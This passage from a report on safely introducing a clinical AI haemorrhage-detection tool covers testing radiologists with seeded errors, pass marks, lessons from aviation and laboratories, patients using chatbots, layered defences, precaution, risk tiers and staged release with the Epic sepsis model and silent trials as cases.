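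In a more recent study of trainees, experience did appear to help. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong, compared with 77.3% when it was right. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of residents in years four and five, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%). Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the junior residents.

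The study design made wrong estimates somewhat easier for the senior residents to spot. They read descriptions of the findings, not images, and each wrong estimate differed from the right one by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who knew what the findings meant could see the contradiction. A radiologist has no such estimate to check when the AI fails to flag a bleed. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the ten readers in the eye-tracking study, who overlooked many of the cancers that the AI had missed, already worked in the NHS breast-screening programme.

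Experience may therefore protect readers better against an explicit error that they can check than against an omission. This would explain why false marks did not sway very experienced readers in the aneurysm study. It fits the mammography experiment less well, because the wrong suggestions there were explicit and still misled experts. Each study had so few readers that the explanation remains a guess.

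Seniority is a reasonable basis for deciding who supervises whom and which staff need protection first, but a hospital can't use it to predict how a particular consultant will behave with a particular tool. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues themselves think training level alone is unlikely to be a sufficient safeguard, and they warn that senior clinicians may dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed.

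### A test for the haemorrhage tool

Suppose a radiologist reads a set of scans with 20 seeded errors, all bleeds that the tool left unflagged, and catches 16. That is 80%, well above the 69% at which the tool breaks even, but the 95% interval (the range of true catch rates compatible with this score) runs from about 56% to 94%. The radiologist could therefore be excellent or worse than break-even.

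With 50 seeded errors, a score of 42 gives an interval of about 71% to 93%, which lies just above the break-even rate. A score of 41 would be too low. If radiologists miss 2% of flagged bleeds instead of 1%, the break-even rate rises to 78%, and even 42 is too low.

The seeded errors have to be hidden among ordinary scans. One possible set looks like this:

| Scans | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
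| Bleeds the tool left unflagged | 50 | Catch rate for misses |
| Healthy scans the tool wrongly flagged | 30 | Catch rate for false flags |
| Flagged bleeds that radiologists often overlook | 20 | How often the radiologist rejects a correct flag |
| Healthy scans without a flag | 150 | How often the radiologist reports a bleed that is not there |

The 250 scans take 12.5 hours at three minutes each, the pace of the training course. The hospital could divide them into five sessions over a year.

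The radiologist works under the normal protocol, so one session yields both the unaided and the assisted result. The first, unaided reading may overstate or understate the radiologist's unaided skill, because the radiologist knows that a second opinion is coming. To check, the hospital can repeat one session with the tool switched off, after a gap long enough for the radiologist to forget the scans. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, left six weeks between readings without and with AI.

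Finding the scans is harder than it sounds. The tool leaves only 50 bleeds unflagged in a whole year, so one test uses up a year's supply, and the hospital's radiologists have already read those scans. There are two tempting shortcuts, and both make the test too easy:

- The hospital could take bleeds that the tool flagged correctly and hide the flags. But a bleed that the model detects tends to be more obvious than one it misses, so radiologists would catch more of them.
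- It could use only the misses that its radiologists caught at the time. That leaves out the 8 bleeds a year that both overlooked, which are exactly the ones a careful reader may fail to see.

A shared bank of scans from many hospitals would solve the shortage of test scans, provided that each hospital first runs its own version of the tool on the shared scans. Otherwise, the hospital would be testing users on errors that their tool doesn't make.

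### Pass marks, retests and what follows a fail

Any pass mark fails some good radiologists and passes some poor ones. The table compares a careful radiologist, whose true detection rate for unflagged bleeds is 84%, with one whose true rate is 69%.

| Pass mark | Chance that the 84% radiologist passes | Chance that the 69% radiologist passes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 79% | 21% |
| 38 of 50 | 95% | 18% |
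| 40 of 50 | 83% | 6% |
| 42 of 50 | 59% | 1% |

A pass mark of 42 out of 50 fails nearly everyone at the break-even rate of 69%, but it also fails two in five careful radiologists. The right mark depends on what happens to those who fail. If they only have to do another practice session, the hospital can accept failing some careful radiologists. If they lose access to the tool, a mark of 38 or 40 is fairer, and patients are no worse off when a radiologist at exactly 69% uses the tool than when there is no tool.

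Any pass mark is easier to reach if users can retake the test. With a pass mark of 38 out of 50, the radiologist who is right 69% of the time has an 18% chance of passing on a single attempt but a 45% chance of passing at least once in three. The hospital should use new scans for each attempt and judge all the attempts together, so that no one passes just by retaking the test.

The response to a failed test should depend on which figure caused the failure. Radiologist B in the first table needs more practice with seeded errors. Meanwhile, a colleague can do a second reading of B's unflagged scans, which is about 70 a month if B reads 1,000 scans a year. If B still fails, the software can hide the flags from B and assign scans in order of clinical urgency. This protects patients because a department of radiologists like B would miss 27 bleeds a year with the tool and 20 without it.

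C needs teaching in head CT and a second reader, with or without AI, so taking the tool away would not help. D needs to see examples of bleeds that the tool found and colleagues missed. None of the three has to stop work, because a radiologist without access can read scans unaided, as everyone did before the hospital bought the tool.

### Models from other fields

In a *checkride*, a pilot flies with an examiner who can refuse the pilot a qualification. Gutfraind and Bier list checkrides among the high-risk engineering practices that are uncommon in AI or entirely new to it. In *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), Ong, Merle and colleagues bring together eye specialists and Lufthansa flight safety staff to ask what medicine could borrow from aviation. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights in good conditions, and the European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training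 every three years.

Ong and colleagues propose that clinicians work through simulated cases in which the AI fails, discuss them afterwards, and have "surprise breaks" during which the tool is off. These breaks test readiness better than a planned session because nobody can prepare for them. They would have to exclude urgent cases.

They also suggest monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI, but this works poorly for the haemorrhage tool. Radiologists who catch 84% of unflagged bleeds and reject every false flag agree with the tool on about 9,004 of 10,000 scans. If they catch only 50% of unflagged bleeds, they agree on about 9,021. The agreement rate stays at 90% in both cases, so monitoring it would not reveal the 17 additional missed bleeds a year.

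The comparison with aviation has other limits. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system above its certified maximum crosswind, so an examiner can test whether they respect that limit. LLMs have no comparable boundary, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge. Testing also hasn't ended overreliance among pilots. In 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 trusted the automatic throttle to hold their speed, did not realise they had set it wrongly, and crashed at San Francisco.

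Laboratory medicine may be the closest model. According to CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, laboratories must assess the competence of everyone who performs tests, at least twice in the first year and at least once a year after that. Staff also need training and assessment when a laboratory buys a new analyser or changes its method. The laboratory must document all six parts of the assessment for each person. The Illinois Department of Public Health lists these parts, which include direct observation, blind samples with known results, and problem solving, and says they apply separately to each test a person may perform.

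Most of this applies directly to AI tools. Blind samples resemble seeded errors, and users would be assessed on each AI tool separately, as technicians are on each test, because a pass on the haemorrhage tool is not evidence that someone can safely use a tool for lung nodules. A model update would call for retesting, as a change of analyser does, although updates may be so frequent that the hospital retests only when the pattern of errors has changed. However, a blind sample shows whether the technician and the analyser together reach the right answer, and is not designed to show whether the technician would notice a wrong one.

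UK breast screening tests reading skill through the PERFORMS scheme, in which screening readers assess sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes and see how their results compare with those of their peers. The UK's programme for diabetic eye disease also tests its graders regularly, which Ong and colleagues describe as rare in medicine once doctors have passed their specialist exams. With a national test set, each hospital doesn't have to find its own cases. To test how well readers work with AI, the organisers would have to add a tool's outputs, including wrong ones, and score how readers respond to them.

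For robotic surgery, hospitals commonly authorise each surgeon individually, after simulator practice and a number of first operations supervised by an experienced colleague. The supervised start is worth copying for the haemorrhage tool, and a second reader could check each new user's first hundred scans. The number of cases completed is less useful as a test of radiologists than of surgeons. A supervisor can see a surgeon's clumsy movement, but the tool fails to flag a bleed in only one of every 200 head CTs on average, so a radiologist could read a hundred scans without facing the error that matters most.

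### Patients as users

Hospitals cannot train or certify the users of some medical AI. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and decided what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might be involved. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites.

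| | LLMs alone | People using the LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using LLMs chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users.

Given the full scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but the conversation logs show that they did so in only 66 to 73% of conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Even when the model mentioned the right condition, many participants did not include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and participants were hardly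 better than chance at picking the right ones.

The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without people would have missed these problems. The models typically passed exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had an LLM play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real participants.

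The data are from autumn 2024, and several newer models have since been released. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap. Participants also imagined their symptoms, so they may have been less attentive or calmer than a frightened patient. Users with medical knowledge can do far better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time with an LLM and 32.4% without one. The two studies used different cases and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of medical knowledge, but medical students probably know which details to give the model and which suggestions to discard.

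If a public tool fails a test, the developer has to change the product. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a chatbot could do the same before giving advice. The developer would then test it again with new people. A hospital that plans to offer such a chatbot to patients can ask for these test results before signing the contract, and should not accept the chatbot's exam scores instead.

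### Cost, artificial conditions and discipline

Testing ten radiologists for 12.5 hours each takes 125 hours a year, three times as long as the training course, and someone has to assemble the scans. US laboratories face a similar burden. In a memo that expired in November 2025, CMS suggested spreading the assessment over the year and combining it with routine work.

A hospital can also run a shorter test that assesses only the department as a whole. If each of the ten radiologists faces 20 seeded errors and together they catch 160 of the 200, the interval for the department's catch rate is about 74% to 85%. It would be somewhat wider if they all read the same scans, because they would tend to miss the same faint bleeds. This test can show that the department is above break-even, but not that each radiologist is. If the tool's errors cause little harm, the hospital may not need even that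 much evidence.

A harder objection to answer is that the test conditions are artificial. Bleeds appear in 28% of the test scans and 5% of real ones, nobody's life depends on the result, and radiologists know that someone has planted errors. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied this problem with a set in which half of the women had cancer, to see how such a high share affects readers. People who expect planted errors probably search harder than usual. If so, a fail is strong evidence of a problem, but a pass shows only what the radiologist can do when searching hard. The protocol's time stamps offer a partial check. If a radiologist spends three minutes on each test scan and one minute on each real scan, the test score does not describe their daily work.

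Staff may also fear that managers will use the scores against them. Guidance for US laboratories explicitly distinguishes competency assessment from performance evaluation, as ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, reported in 2013. At the strict pass mark, a manager who punished every fail would punish two in five careful radiologists for bad luck. Staff who fear punishment also have a reason to learn the test scans by heart and to keep quiet about bleeds they missed on the ward.

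The hospital cannot keep test results completely secret, because it has to act when someone fails. But it can let only radiologists and their assessor see every answer, and show managers only who has access to the tool. The assessor must also be competent. The CMS memo barred colleagues without the required qualifications from assessing their peers. Before the first test, the hospital should state in writing which results will lead to extra training, to supervision or to loss of access, and that no result will count towards pay or promotion.

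## Combining the measures and deciding how much precaution is warranted

When radiologists fail the user test, the hospital may need to fix the interface rather than give them more training. For example, the order of the worklist may have let them guess the flags. Each measure can strengthen or weaken the others, so the hospital has to plan all five together.

### How the measures depend on one another

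A protocol needs an interface that supports it. Radiologists can record a reading before they see the flag only if the software hides the flag until then. If the hospital buys a product that always displays the result, radiologists have to look away to follow the rule. Training needs a test, because only comparing catch rates before and after the course can show whether it worked. Test results depend on the protocol, since a score from radiologists who record a reading before seeing the flags does not apply to a department where they see the flags from the start.

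A redesign can make some training unnecessary. If the software blocks children's scans, nobody has to remember that the tool is for adults. A redesign can also reduce the share of unflagged bleeds that radiologists need to catch. Suppose lowering the alarm threshold raises sensitivity from 90% to 94% and reduces specificity from 90% to 85%. The tool then leaves 30 bleeds a year unflagged instead of 50. If radiologists still miss 1% of flagged bleeds, the tool breaks even when they catch 49% of the unflagged ones, compared with 69% before.

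That also makes the user test easier. A radiologist who caught 16 of 20 seeded errors had a true catch rate between about 56% and 94%. That result was inconclusive against a break-even rate of 69% but is good enough against 49%. However, if the extra false flags lead radiologists to miss 2% of flagged bleeds, the break-even rate rises to 65% and the short test is inconclusive again.

The new threshold also makes the other measures outdated. The share of flags that are correct has fallen from 32% to 25%, so the hospital has to update the figure on the screen and in the training course. Some of the seeded errors are no longer errors, because the tool now flags those bleeds. It therefore makes sense to settle the redesign first, then write the protocol and adapt the interface together, then train users, and test them last.

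### The haemorrhage example recalculated

The table combines the new threshold with the other measures. It assumes that the protocol, interface, training and testing together keep the catch rate at 70%, rather than the uncontrolled tool's 50%, and that radiologists miss 1% of flagged bleeds throughout.

| | False flags | Unflagged bleeds | Catch rate | Total missed bleeds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
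| No tool | – | – | – | 20 |
| Uncontrolled tool | 950 | 50 | 50% | 4.5 + 25 = 29.5 |
| New threshold only | 1,425 | 30 | 50% | 4.7 + 15 = 19.7 |
| Other measures only | 950 | 50 | 70% | 4.5 + 15 = 19.5 |
| All measures | 1,425 | 30 | 70% | 4.7 + 9 = 13.7 |

Either change alone only brings the hospital back to where it was without the tool. Together they prevent 6.3 misses a year compared with unaided reading. Compared with using the tool unchanged, the new threshold alone prevents 9.8 misses a year, the other measures alone prevent 10, and the combination prevents 15.8. The combined effect is smaller than the sum of 19.8 because more alert radiologists would have caught some of the bleeds that the tool now flags anyway.

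Adding the new threshold to the other measures produces 475 more false flags a year, or about 82 for each additional bleed found. That is worthwhile as long as radiologists keep taking the flags seriously. If they began to miss 2% of flagged bleeds, the total number of missed bleeds would be 18.4, and at about 2.3% the new threshold would no longer have any benefit.

The 70% may also be harder to reach than it looks. If the 8 unflagged bleeds that even careful radiologists overlook are all among the 30 that remain, careful reading catches only 22 of them, or 73%. The hospital would then rely on radiologists to stay almost as alert as they were before it introduced the tool.

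### Why layers of defence do not simply multiply

Safety engineers call the use of several overlapping protections *defence in depth*. In the psychologist James Reason's *Swiss cheese model*, each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together reduce infections substantially. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts this approach with the search for one extremely dependable technique, and argues that very high safety usually requires several layers because no single technique is good enough.

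Suppose a radiologist, a second radiologist and the treating doctor each catch 70% of the errors that reach them. If their failures are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But the same busy night can weaken all three at once. Say each of them catches 80% of errors on three quarters of shifts and only 40% on the remaining quarter. The average is still 70%, but the share that gets through is now:

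0.75 × 0.2³ + 0.25 × 0.6³ = 0.006 + 0.054 = 6%

That is more than twice as many errors, and nine in ten of them get past the checks on bad shifts. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would reduce the share of errors missed to 3.4%. If better staffing instead raised the catch rate of each of the three checks on bad shifts from 40% to 60%, the share would fall to 2.2%. The hospital should therefore look for a shared cause before it adds another check.

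Nuclear engineers have a standard correction for this problem, in a method called THERP. They take the probability *k* that a check fails on its own and shift it towards certainty by a degree of dependence *a*:

probability that a check fails after the previous one has failed = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

THERP sets *a* at 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. With these values, three checks that each miss 30% of errors on their own together let through 3.4%, 4.8% and 12.7% of errors.

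Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that engineers have used these values for over four decades without a documented basis. Their estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate is very rough because it rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, but the results give no reason to assume that the failures are independent. In the same preliminary analysis, dependence was weaker when the two actions took place in different parts of the control display. By analogy, a second radiologist with a separate worklist may provide more protection than one who looks at a colleague's screen.

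Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a child, but this layer of protection is weaker than it looks. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital, where the rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses checked independently for only 36 of these doses (1%). For 92.5%, the check was *primed*, meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Required double-checks had no significant association with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), although each check took an average of 6.4 minutes. The study shows that requiring a second signature does not ensure an independent check. With so few independent checks, it provides little evidence of how well those work.

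The reasons are largely working conditions. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that nurses used primed checks because they were short of staff and time, and that some thought an independent check unnecessary for familiar medicines. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and also list interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. They recommend concentrating independent checks on higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them. For the haemorrhage tool, this favours a few blinded second readings of disputed scans over a routine countersignature on every report.

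*Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* advises clinicians not to treat an LLM's agreement with them as independent confirmation, because both may be reasoning from the same incomplete data and the same assumptions.

### The precautionary principle

The figure of 13.7 misses depends on a catch rate that the hospital has not yet confirmed in practice. The *precautionary principle* applies to decisions like this one, where serious harm is possible but the evidence is incomplete. It comes from environmental policy and has a weak and a strong form.

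The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this principle, the hospital should hide the haemorrhage tool's flags during the first reading without waiting for proof that they make radiologists careless. But this version does not require anyone to prove that the tool is safe, and it covers only measures that are worth their cost.

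The *Wingspread Statement* of 1998 is stronger. It extends precaution to human health and places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. It also calls for an open process that includes the people who may be affected, and for examining all the alternatives, "including no action".

Part of the argument for shifting the burden is that the party threatening damage may hold most of the information about it. Judge Weeramantry reasoned this way in his dissenting opinion in the 1995 *Nuclear Tests* case. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis of AI regulation, cites his dissent and extends the reasoning to AI developers, who should understand the threat from their products before selling them. It also describes a weaker reading, on which precaution justifies restrictions but does not require them.

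By this reasoning, the maker should show how many bleeds the model misses and in which patients, because it knows how the model was trained and tested. The hospital should show that its radiologists' catch rate with the tool is high enough, because only the hospital can find out how they behave when using it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, reaches a related conclusion about English law. She proposes shifting part of the burden of justification from individual clinicians to those who design, approve and endorse a tool, although clinicians would stay responsible for their decisions. She also argues that courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control, which gives a hospital another reason to store every first reading.

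Nobody can prove that a tool will never cause harm, so the standard of proof has to be one that a hospital can meet. Makers of medical devices already have to write *safety cases*, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as demonstrations that a product stays within the regulator's maximum level of risk. The hospital in the example could set its own limit at 20 missed bleeds a year, the number it would miss without the tool. Its safety case would then have to show that the catch rate stays above break-even, including on night shifts.

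Precaution is also a reason to prefer steps that the hospital can undo. The hospital can keep the old worklist running, retain the right to return to the previous version of the model, and avoid cutting radiologists' posts based on early results. Switching off the software takes minutes, but rebuilding a department's staff or their skill at reading scans without it could take years. The harm from a missed bleed may be irreversible, so being able to switch the tool off limits how many patients are harmed but does not protect the first one.

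### What waiting costs

The most serious objection to precaution is that delay also harms patients. If the tool works, radiologists without it will miss bleeds they could have found in time. In the haemorrhage example, "no action" means another 20 missed bleeds a year. The law can recognise such harm. According to Berz, English courts have been willing to scrutinise a failure to use available diagnostic technology where even a small chance of serious harm made that failure indefensible. However, she rejects the idea that better statistics alone oblige a doctor to use an AI tool.

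Suppose the hospital could launch the tool now or wait six months. If the measures work, the tool prevents 6.3 misses a year, so the delay forgoes about 3.2. If the catch rate drops to 50% but nothing else goes wrong, the total is 19.7, about the same as without the tool. In a bad deployment, radiologists also tire of the false flags and miss just over 3% of flagged bleeds instead of 1%. The total then rises to about 29.5, so the launch adds 9.5 misses a year, or about 4.8 in six months. Let *p* be the probability that the deployment turns out badly. Waiting is better if:

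*p* × 4.75 > (1 − *p*) × 3.15

This holds when *p* is above about 40%. On these numbers alone, a hospital that estimates a 25% chance of failure should launch immediately.

The sum assumes that someone would notice a bad deployment and end it after six months. If it took a year, the added misses would double to 9.5, and waiting would be better at any *p* above about 25%. The same threshold applies if the hospital instead considers a miss caused by the tool twice as bad as one the tool failed to prevent. Like the earlier calculations, the sum counts only missed bleeds, and it also ignores staff time. The hospital also cannot reliably estimate *p* until it has tested its radiologists.

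Another omission is what the hospital does with the six months. If it learns nothing, it will face the same decision with the same risks at the end, so the delay makes sense only if the hospital should not use the tool at all. A delay is worthwhile when the hospital uses it for something that could change the decision, such as a user test or a repair to the worklist.

A short trial changes the calculation because the hospital can learn while putting fewer patients at risk. A silent trial, in which clinicians do not see the output, endangers nobody but cannot measure the catch rate. The table therefore compares the options with a one-month live trial, after which the hospital continues the deployment if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

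| Missed bleeds over six months, compared with no tool | If the deployment is good | If the deployment is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 3.2 fewer | 4.8 more |
| Wait six months | No change | No change |
| One-month live trial | 3.2 fewer | 0.8 more |

Waiting is better than running the trial only if the chance of a bad deployment is above about 80%, whereas it is better than a full launch once that chance is above 40%. The trial is never worse than launching at once, as long as its result is correct. If it detected only half of bad deployments, the 80% threshold would fall to about 53%.

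The hospital cannot tell from missed bleeds alone whether the deployment is good or bad. A bad deployment would produce only two or three missed bleeds in a month, compared with about one in a good deployment, and the hospital might not discover them in time. During the trial, it needs measures that respond faster, such as the time stamps of the first readings and a department-wide test that mixes seeded errors with correct flags.

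The precautionary principle is still useful alongside these calculations. *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, an article on AI in human genomics, describes it as a guide that tips the benefit of the doubt towards protecting health, not as a tool that produces decisions. The hospital can use the principle to decide who has to produce the evidence and the calculations to help judge how long to wait for it.

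### Scaling precaution to the risk

A hospital that required a randomised trial of every AI tool would never finish testing them, and it would have less time for the dangerous ones. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu propose sorting black-box tools, whose reasoning people cannot readily inspect, by *implementation risk*. They argue that the risk of a tool's outputs matters more than whether anyone can explain them, since doctors also prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works.

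The hospital first asks whether there is a reasonable scientific case for the tool, and rejects the tool if there is none. It then looks for practical obstacles, such as old equipment or biased data. Finally, it weighs the harms against the benefits and assigns a tier.

| Tier | Ethics committee approval | Human oversight | Evidence to collect | Examples given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk (standard use) | Not needed | Minimal | Monitoring in use | LLM-written discharge summaries; diagnostic image analysis |
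| Moderate risk (innovative use) | Needed | People review the outputs | Comparison with current practice, for example in a randomised trial | LLM triage in emergency departments; allocation of donor livers |
| High risk (experimental use) | Needed | People review the outputs | Offline validation, then early live studies of safety, usefulness and human factors | Choosing embryos for fertility treatment |

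Allen and colleagues' main example, which they rate as moderate, is an LLM that talks patients through the risks of surgery before they consent. They suggest that the surgeon at first reviews every patient's consent, and later perhaps only the conversations that the tool, a clinician or the patient has marked as difficult. Patients could refuse the tool and speak to a clinician instead.

To estimate the risk, the hospital multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity and by the uncertainty of both estimates. Uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence, which is rated from 0 to 1, so halving the confidence doubles the estimated risk. This makes the hospital more cautious about harms when the evidence is weak. But Allen and colleagues apply the same formula to benefits. If the formula is taken literally, a benefit with weak evidence scores higher than the same benefit with strong evidence.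 A cautious hospital would multiply benefits by its confidence instead.

The proposal is also more permissive than the *Wingspread Statement*. If experts reasonably disagree about whether a tool's benefits outweigh its risks, the hospital may still consider it, with the safeguards its tier requires. Allen and colleagues deliberately set no numerical boundaries between tiers and leave the clinicians involved to weigh the benefits and risks through discussion. This approach can be applied to very different tools, but two hospitals could put the same tool in different tiers, and a team that is keen on a product might choose the tier that requires the least work.

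The proposal places diagnostic image analysis in the minimal tier, which is hard to reconcile with the haemorrhage example. It defines standard use as adding no risk beyond what current practice accepts. Without controls, the haemorrhage tool adds 9.5 missed bleeds a year, so it does not meet that definition until the hospital knows its radiologists' catch rate. Moderate-risk tools can also go straight to a comparative trial, because the proposal calls for early human-factors studies only in the high-risk tier. A hospital that follows the proposal should also test users of moderate-risk tools.

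Regulators also use risk classes, but they classify something different. The FDA sorts medical devices into classes I, II and III by intended use and risk, and the EU's AI Act has four levels, from minimal to unacceptable. According to Allen and colleagues, makers of low-risk products can generally certify them themselves, while higher-risk products need a regulator's approval. They rate the consent tool as moderate-risk in their own scheme, but expect it to fall into class II or III in the United States and to count as high-risk in the EU. The difference is even greater for image analysis, which is minimal-risk in their examples but high-risk under the AI Act if the device is in class IIa or above.

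The schemes can differ without either being wrong, because a regulator assesses a product for its intended use across a whole market, whereas the Oxford tiers concern what one hospital plans to do with it. Approval means that the maker has met the requirements for that class of product, but it does not show whether a hospital's night shift will notice a bleed the AI has missed.

The choice of measures can follow the same logic. For simple tools whose failure would do little damage, Gutfraind and Bier recommend mostly passive protections, such as fail-safe design and limits on access. They recommend adding training, incident-response teams, formal hazard analysis and monitoring after release as a system's value and complexity increase. A program that sorts appointment letters might need only the passive protections, while the haemorrhage tool needs all of these measures.

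The hospital should therefore assign a tier to each use of a tool, not to the product as a whole. Sorting the queue while radiologists read every scan would start as moderate risk, and could move to minimal once tests showed a catch rate safely above break-even. Letting the same software clear scans that no radiologist reads would be experimental, however well it had sorted the queue. Allen and colleagues also want hospitals to review the tier as a system changes, so an update that altered which bleeds the haemorrhage tool misses could return queue sorting to the moderate tier.

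## Releasing the tool in stages and watching it in use

Queue sorting starts in the moderate tier, so the hospital needs evidence from live use before it can treat the haemorrhage tool as routine. In a *staged release*, the hospital collects that evidence while few patients depend on the tool. It extends the tool to more staff and patients in steps, and decides before each step what result would justify the next.

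Proposals differ in the number of steps. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, describe four for medical AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists six for tools that help choose drugs for an irregular heartbeat, with a randomised trial as the fifth. Both include a silent trial before any clinician sees the output. Xu and colleagues add that success at one step should not automatically lead to the next. They require each move to have acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, named clinical and technical owners, a way to reverse it, and a written list of unresolved risks. Their paper does not test the design, but a hospital can adopt these requirements at little cost.

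Five stages suit the haemorrhage tool. The numbers in the conditions are invented.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Owner | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past data | Does the tool work on this hospital's scans? | A year of stored scans with 500 bleeds | Imaging data lead | Sensitivity clearly above 85%, and no scanner or patient group far below the rest |
| 2. Silent trial | Does it still work on live scans? | 1,000 consecutive scans, output hidden | Radiology IT lead | Results match stage 1 and arrive in time; no flag on the wrong patient |
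| 3. Pilot | Can trained users work with it safely? | Three radiologists for a month, nights included | Head of radiology | Users follow the protocol and read as carefully as before |
| 4. Wider release | Does this hold for everyone? | All ten radiologists for six months | Head of radiology | The department catches at least 160 of 200 seeded errors; no stop rule triggered |
| 5. Routine use | Is it still safe? | Continuous monitoring | Head of radiology, reporting to the patient safety committee | None; a change in the tool or the hospital reopens an earlier stage |

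The five measures need not all be ready at the start. The hospital has to finish the redesign before the silent trial, because changing the alarm threshold or the age filter later would mean the trial had tested a different tool. The interface and the protocol must be ready for the pilot. Pilot users complete the training and pass the user test before they see their first flag, and everyone else does so before the wider release. The hospital should also test all ten radiologists' unaided reading before the pilot, as a baseline. Stage 1 supplies many of the training and test cases.

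### Past data and the Epic sepsis model

Testing on past data is the cheapest stage and endangers nobody, but US health systems have often started using sepsis prediction tools without this testing, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The best-known example is a model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records company. More than half of US hospitals used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

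Researchers at Michigan published an independent test of the first version in 2021, when it was already in wide use. They measured its *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had given an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 in nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

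Part of the gap arose because the researchers left out scores from after a clinician had intervened, when a warning no longer helps. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study whose researchers suspect that the patient data fed to the model reflect the doctors' own suspicions. For example, the record shows when a doctor has ordered a test for sepsis. A hospital testing a tool on past data therefore has to give it only the data that were available when the result would have been needed. For the haemorrhage tool, that means the scan as it left the scanner, without marks that a radiologist added later.

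The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier tests, so a hospital could not have relied on anyone else's figure.

Epic has since replaced the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 2 came out in November 2022, uses a different type of algorithm and learns from each hospital's own data. The multicentre validation covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, much better than the first version's. But performance still differed widely between institutions and most alerts were still false, so the researchers advise every hospital to run its own validation. A spokesperson told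 the journalist Anuja Vaidya that Epic also recommends local validation and customisation in its guidance to customers. Local training makes local validation more necessary, because each hospital now runs a slightly different model.

### What a silent trial can find

A tool that does well on stored data can fail on live data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data. No clinician saw the failed predictions, so they could not affect any infant's care.

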